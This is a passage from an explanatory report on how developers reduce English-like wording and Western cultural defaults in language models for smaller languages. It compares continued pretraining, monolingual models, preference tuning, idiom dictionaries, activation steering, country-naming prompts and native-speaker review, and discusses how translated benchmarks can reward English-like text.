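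| Models for one language | Parameters | Poor grammar, English patterns | Weak reasoning |
| Preference tuning | Parameters | English patterns | Native answers to learn from |
| Idiom dictionaries | The prompt | Lack of skill | A good dictionary and a way to search it |
| Activation steering | Hidden states | Lack of skill, wrong-language output | Access to the model's internals |
| Prompts that name a country | The prompt | Norm defaults | Risk of stereotypes |
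| Asking the user | The conversation | Norm defaults | An extra question |
| Review by native speakers | The finished text | Faults that a reader can notice | Speakers' time |

### Native text and the Gates coalition

Rebalanced sampling only repeats text that a developer already has, so smaller languages also need additional text, some of which already exists. For *Goldfish*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) gathered text in 350 languages. For 106 of them, they found more text than there is in FineWeb2, a large multilingual web collection. They attribute this partly to looking for sources in each language instead of relying on software to identify languages on the web.

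A new coalition plans to build openly licensed datasets and benchmarks for languages that AI now serves poorly, and to turn the data into working tools, while protecting privacy, consent and data sovereignty. Its goal is for an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak these languages to be able to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), published in September, lists 60 members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, the World Bank and groups that already work on African and Indian languages, such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat.

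The announcement did not include a finished dataset or benchmark, and the members gave themselves a year to work out the coalition's structure. According to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026), a secretariat will track what each member has promised. Google was already funding Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district in India. The coalition is less than three months old, so it is too early to measure its effect. CODI, a member that campaigns for a multilingual internet, has called for follow-through and asked developers to test their systems in low-resource languages.

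The goal is access, which is easier to achieve than reducing bias. A chatbot that writes understandable Yoruba with English patterns and assumes American law could still count as a tool people can use in their own language. In the text of the commitment, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the members argue that technology is no longer the barrier. That may be true of basic skill in languages that lack text. But models' writing in German and Spanish still often resembles translation, even though both languages have plenty of native text, so more text alone is unlikely to remove English patterns.

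### Fairer tokenisers and continued pretraining

Camara's test with Guarani and Quechua showed that a vocabulary better suited to a language reduces the extra tokens its speakers pay for. Chang and colleagues gave every language its own tokeniser with 50,000 pieces. They also adjusted the amount of training text for differences between scripts. Khmer takes 3.91 times as many bytes as English for the same content, so a Khmer model received that many times more training bytes than an English one.

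A developer who changes an existing model's tokeniser has to train the model on the new tokens. The change mainly improves the model's skill and lowers its running cost. The model can still learn English-like Khmer if its Khmer training text was translated from English.

Continued pretraining, which is further training on text in the smaller language, affects wording more directly. Kunz and colleagues compared Llama 3 with a version adapted to Swedish. The table shows how often each model preferred an idiomatic Swedish subtitle to an unnatural translation, with and without five sentences of context.

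| Model | No context | Five sentences of context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40.5% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 39.3% | 43.8% |
| Swedish version | 43.0% | 51.3% |
| Swedish version, instruction-tuned | 44.0% | 46.5% |

With context, the Swedish version did 8.7 points better than the original, but it still preferred the translation about half the time. The difference was only 2.7 points between the instruction-tuned versions, which are closer to what people use. Tuning on translated or English-like answers could have undone part of the gain, but these figures can't show the cause.

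Swallow's results in Japanese were similar. The extra training seemed to help but didn't solve the problem. There is less evidence that this kind of training changes a model's norms. Luther and Brown say attempts to do so in Sweden and Japan had limited results, and note that a developer might need a separate model for each culture.

### Models for one language

A model trained on only one language has no English grammar to carry over into its output. The Goldfish suite consists of 1,154 such models covering 350 languages, many of which have models for several training set sizes. Each model has at most 125 million parameters and was trained on an amount of text equivalent to at most 1 gigabyte of English. Before Goldfish, 215 of the languages had no public single-language model that could generate text.

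The Goldfish models predicted text better than all four larger multilingual models in the comparison for 98 of 204 languages. Some of those larger models were very weak. BLOOM, with 7.1 billion parameters, did worse in 20 of 46 languages than a simple program that predicts each token from only the one before it. The next table compares Goldfish with two newer multilingual models about eight times its size. Scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the languages in each test.

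| Test | Guessing | Goldfish | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 50.0 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 77.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 25.0 | 28.2 | 22.7 | 28.9 |
| Cause and effect | 50.0 | 55.1 | 59.7 | 55.9 |
| Choosing the right story ending | 50.0 | 52.3 | 58.5 | 55.1 |

The Goldfish models match or slightly beat the larger models on grammar but score close to chance on everything else, so they are of little use as chatbots. However, training all 1,154 of them took less than 1/1,900 of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

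Leaving English text out of a model's training data doesn't remove English patterns from the text that remains. Kunz used the Goldfish design for the translation experiments described earlier, and those models picked up traces of the languages their training text had been translated from.

*Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) continues this work with small monolingual and multilingual models. They matched or beat Qwen3.5 4B and Gemma 3 4B on grammar and text prediction in most of the target languages, although the smallest had less than 1/22 as many parameters. The monolingual models generally did better than the multilingual ones on grammar and single sentences. For the smaller languages, the multilingual models often did better on whole paragraphs, and Northern Sámi, the smallest language in the study, benefited most consistently from multilingual training.

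Language communities have also built single-language models. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) lists several, including Minerva for Italian, Tucano for Portuguese and Bielik for Polish. All three languages have far more text than Yoruba or Northern Sámi, so the success of these models would not show that single-language training works for the smallest languages.

Combining languages in a regional model does not always improve the results for each one. *MGhana-ST* (2026) tested speech translation for four Ghanaian varieties, comparing a separate model for each with a single model for all four. The shared model lowered the BLEU score for Ewe from 15.5 to 8.5 and for Fante from 47.6 to 42.5. The scores for Ga and Twi changed no more than chance would explain. Fante had only 1.6 hours of training speech, and Ewe is the least closely related of the four. The Ewe recordings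 also came from a different source, so Ewe's drop may have little to do with the language itself.

### Preference tuning with native answers

Guo and colleagues tried to train English patterns out of finished models. They took essays and answers to questions from datasets originally written in Chinese, and had a model translate each text into English and back. They used the original as the preferred answer and the back-translation as the rejected one. They discarded pairs that were almost identical or too different, so that the two texts would differ in style but not in meaning.

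They then used direct preference optimisation, which compares the model during training with a frozen copy from before:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(new P(native) / old P(native)) − log(new P(back-translated) / old P(back-translated))])

P is the probability that a model gives to an answer, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the effect. Suppose β is 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the native answer and halves that of the other, the expression in brackets becomes 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.626. The training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss.

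The table shows how far vocabulary and syntax diverge from human text, where lower is better. The "after" columns give a range because either Llama or Qwen could supply the back-translations.

| Task | Model | Vocabulary: before | After | Syntax: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Llama-3.1 | 34.89 | 34.56–35.06 | 12.63 | 11.75–12.59 |
| Essays | Qwen2 | 41.45 | 40.58–40.60 | 22.66 | 21.46–22.41 |
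| Questions | Llama-3.1 | 28.05 | 28.01–28.04 | 12.19 | 9.44–9.79 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 28.09 | 26.92–27.58 | 12.25 | 10.78–11.19 |

The best result was a 23% drop in syntactic divergence, for Llama's answers to questions. Vocabulary hardly changed, and in one case got slightly worse. In one example of the improvement, Llama had ended a school essay about a table-tennis contest with "the winner was announced", a passive that is grammatical in Chinese but rare and too formal. After tuning, it wrote that the fastest person had won the championship.

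It is unclear how much of the gain comes from removing English patterns. Rejected answers that a model had only paraphrased worked almost as well as those back-translated through English, so the tuning may mostly teach models to write less like a machine. Back-translating through Japanese or French as well would help separate the effect of removing English patterns from that of removing machine-like style. The method also changes only how the text is written, so a model could learn to write more natural Chinese and still assume American norms.

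The larger obstacle is a lack of data. Guo and colleagues found no suitable French dataset that wasn't a translation, and they got only 958 usable French examples from a multilingual collection of native answers. They tested no low-resource languages. Other researchers get around the shortage by translating. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) used a GPT-5 model to translate 3,000 English preference pairs into each of five languages, including Swahili and Bengali. Both answers in each pair are translations, so tuning on them can teach a model which answer is more helpful but not which wording a Swahili speaker would use.

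*Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025) describes how to build Slovene preference pairs from the output of two models, using automatic filters instead of human judges. The aim is to improve the translation of large English collections into Slovene. Better translations should make later models more capable, but those models would also be trained on more translated Slovene. Cleaning the translations used for tuning reduces the risk from translated text but does not remove it.

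Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, use on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own output instead of from translated answers. They start with a model pretrained on the target language and briefly teach it to follow instructions in English. The model then writes answers in the target language, a second model judges them, and training makes the better ones more probable. The model being trained never copies the judge's writing, which may be poor.

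Samuel and colleagues tested their method in a case study on Norwegian Bokmål, in which native speakers judged the fluency of the results. It did better than training on machine-translated answers or tuning on several other languages. Even small amounts of translated text in the training answers did harm. The method is probably the most promising way to tune a model for a language without native answers, but it requires a model that already writes the language fluently, so Fongbe or Tzotzil would first need much more text.

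### Idiom dictionaries

Software could search a dictionary for idioms and add their meanings to the prompt, so that the model wouldn't need to have learned them. The closest test is in MIDI, where Almheiri and colleagues gave models an English explanation of each idiom and an example of its use. In the low-resource languages, Llama-3.1 8B chose the right figurative meaning 73.7% of the time, compared with 43.4% when given the idiom alone. Mixtral improved from 43.4% to 72.2%, but the small model Qwen-3 4B only from 23.7% to 31.7%.

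These gains are the most we could expect from a dictionary. The researchers always supplied the correct explanation, but a real program would have to recognise the idiom, whose word endings may vary and whose parts may be separated by other words. Some of the improvement may also come from the example sentence. The test covered only figurative uses. Strong models already tend to read idioms figuratively when the writer means them literally, and a dictionary entry could make that worse.

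To write with idioms, a model has to search in the other direction, from a meaning to a suitable phrase. A dictionary could stop it from inventing Persian proverbs, but wouldn't make the surrounding text sound Persian. GPT-5 had the idioms and their meanings when it drafted MIDI's dialogues, but its Yoruba still needed rewriting.

### Activation steering

Almheiri and colleagues also tried to improve idiom understanding by steering the model's hidden states. Each steering vector was the average state for prompts that required reasoning minus the average for those that required remembered facts. While the model answered, they added 0.1 times the vector to push it toward reasoning, or subtracted the same amount to push it toward memory. They made one set of vectors from MIDI and another from MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the average gain in percentage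 points.

| Model | Direction | Source of the vector | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Memory | MIDI | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Reasoning | MIDI | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Memory | MMLU-Pro | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Reasoning | MMLU-Pro | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-3 4B | Memory | MIDI | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
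| Qwen-3 4B | Reasoning | MIDI | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-3 4B | Memory | MMLU-Pro | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.26 |
| Qwen-3 4B | Reasoning | MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

The gains were largest in the low-resource languages, but they were tiny. Most of those languages have about 100 idioms in MIDI, so one more correct answer raises the recall score by about one percentage point. The researchers also tried 15 or more layers and reported the best one separately for each language and task. With that many attempts, some layer will often gain an answer by chance. Opposite directions both seemed to help, which is another reason for doubt, although the researchers think memory and reasoning may work together on idioms. The experiment would have been more convincing if the researchers had chosen the layer on one set of idioms and measured the gain on another.

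These vectors don't represent the difference between English and Yoruba, so even a reliable gain would be a gain in skill. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) describes a method that does steer language. It uses as few as 50 sentences to find which of the roughly 4,000 or 5,000 numbers in a model's hidden state differ most for the target language. It then replaces 400 of those numbers while the model processes an English sentence to translate.

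This method could switch the output to French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese when the prompt didn't name a language. Replacing more of the numbers produced the right language more often but made the translations worse. The method is useful against wrong-language output, but the tests don't show whether the resulting French has English patterns.

### Prompts that name a country

Many of the easiest remedies for a model's default to one culture's norms involve telling it which country to consider. Luther and Brown gave eight models a survey on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, either without naming a country or with an instruction to reflect one of six countries. They measured the distance between a model and a country by adding up the differences on all six dimensions. With the instruction, seven of the eight models moved closer to the named countries overall. DeepSeek-V3.1's total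 distance fell 24%, from 1,037 to 792 points, while Llama 3.1 moved away from five of the six countries.

The results also varied by country:

| Country named | Change in distance, all models |
|---|---|
| India | −22.3% |
| Japan | −19.1% |
| China | −17.2% |
| United States | −13.2% |
| Iran | +3.5% |
| France | +13.6% |

Naming France made the models' answers less French. All eight models' answers were closer to the United States than to France, by an average of 72 points, apparently because the models gave generic Western answers when asked to act French.

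Naming a country in the prompt can also exaggerate some differences between countries and miss others. When the prompt named Japan, the models' answers showed signs of stereotypes. They were surprisingly strict about following company rules and gave free time less importance than Japanese people do in the real survey. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 changed their answers most from country to country, and Luther and Brown think they changed them too much. Japan scores very high on a dimension about competitiveness and achievement, but models gave it low scores, and the prompt didn't help.

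A second study, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), compared naming a country with changing the language. For six models answering in English with no country named, the average gap from China was about 37 points per dimension. Asking in Chinese reduced it to 32, and naming China in an English prompt reduced it to 26. Doing both reduced it to 29, which was less effective than naming China in English. Luther and Brown count a gap of 15 to 20 points as a loose match, and GPT-5 and the two DeepSeek models never came that close to China.

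Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested five open models with ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, on subjects such as happiness, trust and national pride. They placed the answers on a two-dimensional map of countries' values and measured the distance to each country. They tried the simple prompt "You are a citizen of X" and also used software that tries many instructions and keeps those that bring a model closest to the survey results. They then tested these instructions on countries the software had not used.

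| Model | No country | "You are a citizen of X" | Best type of optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The simple prompt reduced the average distance by between 29% and 56%. Optimised prompts did better in four of the five models, but some prompts made the answers worse for particular countries. The answers improved most for countries far from the models' Western default. With an optimised prompt, GPT-OSS 120B's answers moved 4.29 units closer to Jordan and only 0.14 closer to the United States.

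These are large gains for one line of text, but all three studies used survey questions with fixed answers. Eren and colleagues caution that a shorter distance on their map doesn't necessarily make written advice more appropriate. Arif and colleagues found a gap between multiple-choice answers and written advice. The instruction is also poorly suited to giving advice. Someone in Jordan who asks how to settle a family argument wants useful advice, and a model that answers as an average Jordanian may ignore how much Jordanians differ.

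### Asking the user, and asking native speakers

For questions about law and public services, a chatbot can ask which country's rules apply. This avoids stereotyping, because the chatbot doesn't have to assume anything about the user's values. It also helps the Chinese student in Germany, since a model that went by language would apply the wrong country's law. However, it adds a message to the conversation, which users may find annoying when a general answer would do.

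The evidence for having models ask which country the user means is indirect. Wang and Suresh's audit suggests that models often avoid assuming the wrong country by not settling on one, which doesn't solve the user's problem. Naming the country helped in the study by Arif and colleagues, but the researchers supplied the name themselves. A product test would also have to show that models ask when the answer depends on the country and don't ask when it doesn't. A model that knows little Ghanaian law will still give a poor answer after the user says "Ghana".

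Native speakers can correct any kind of fault in a finished text, provided they notice it. Their review works best when they compare two versions. Under the guidelines in *Norwegian Fluency Annotation*, reviewers choose the more fluent of two answers, or call them equal, and ignore accuracy, length and creativity. A fluent answer should look as if a native speaker wrote it and keep to one written form of Norwegian. Without the rule to judge only fluency, reviewers might prefer a more helpful answer even if its language is worse.

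Native-speaker reviewers can't easily detect patterns that appear only across many texts. Their time is also expensive, and the languages that most need review often have the fewest trained readers. It therefore makes sense to have them review important texts, such as medical leaflets and asylum statements, and check samples of everything else.

### When the test rewards the fault

Developers choose between remedies by comparing scores, so a test that favours English-like text can lead them to the wrong choice. Many multilingual tests are translations from English. FLORES, which Chang and colleagues used to measure how well models predict text, consists of English sentences that professionals translated into about 200 languages. The reading test in their comparison also uses passages from FLORES.

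Models in Kunz's experiments seemed to learn the patterns of translated text. A model that has learned English-like Zulu might therefore score better on Zulu sentences translated from English than a model that has learned native Zulu. This flaw probably didn't create Goldfish's lead, because the multilingual models had more English to learn from. But a developer who uses a translated test to compare two versions of a multilingual model could pick the more English-like one.

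Knowledge tests can fail to detect majority-language bias even when they are not translations. On a Chinese exam benchmark, Qwen2 scored 80% and Llama-3.1 scored 55%, yet Guo and colleagues found Llama's Chinese closer to human writing. Their preference tuning improved the writing but changed the exam scores by less than half a point.

Automatic judges are more flexible, but they are least reliable where developers need them most. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2026) collected 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties and asked people which answer in each pair was more native-like. Language models judging the same pairs did worse than the human annotators, but they improved when they saw both answers together and had a detailed list of criteria.

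Whitehouse and colleagues then substantially improved the judges by training them on the human ratings, and showed that these judges could help train other models, though some differences from human judgement remained. If a judge scores translated wording slightly higher, a model trained on those scores will learn to produce more of it, and its scores from the same judge will rise. Translation metrics that favour literal output carry the same risk. The method of Samuel and colleagues limits this effect because the judge can only choose among answers that a fluent model has written, and native speakers make the final assessment.

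Measures of naturalness avoid some of these problems, but they require native text for comparison and software that can analyse its grammar, and most low-resource languages lack one or both. Guo and colleagues argue that naturalness shouldn't be the priority for these languages until models reach a basic level of skill. That is reasonable for a language in which a chatbot can't yet write a clear sentence. But developers may reach that level by using translated training text and translated tests, and only later start checking whether the output sounds like the language's speakers.
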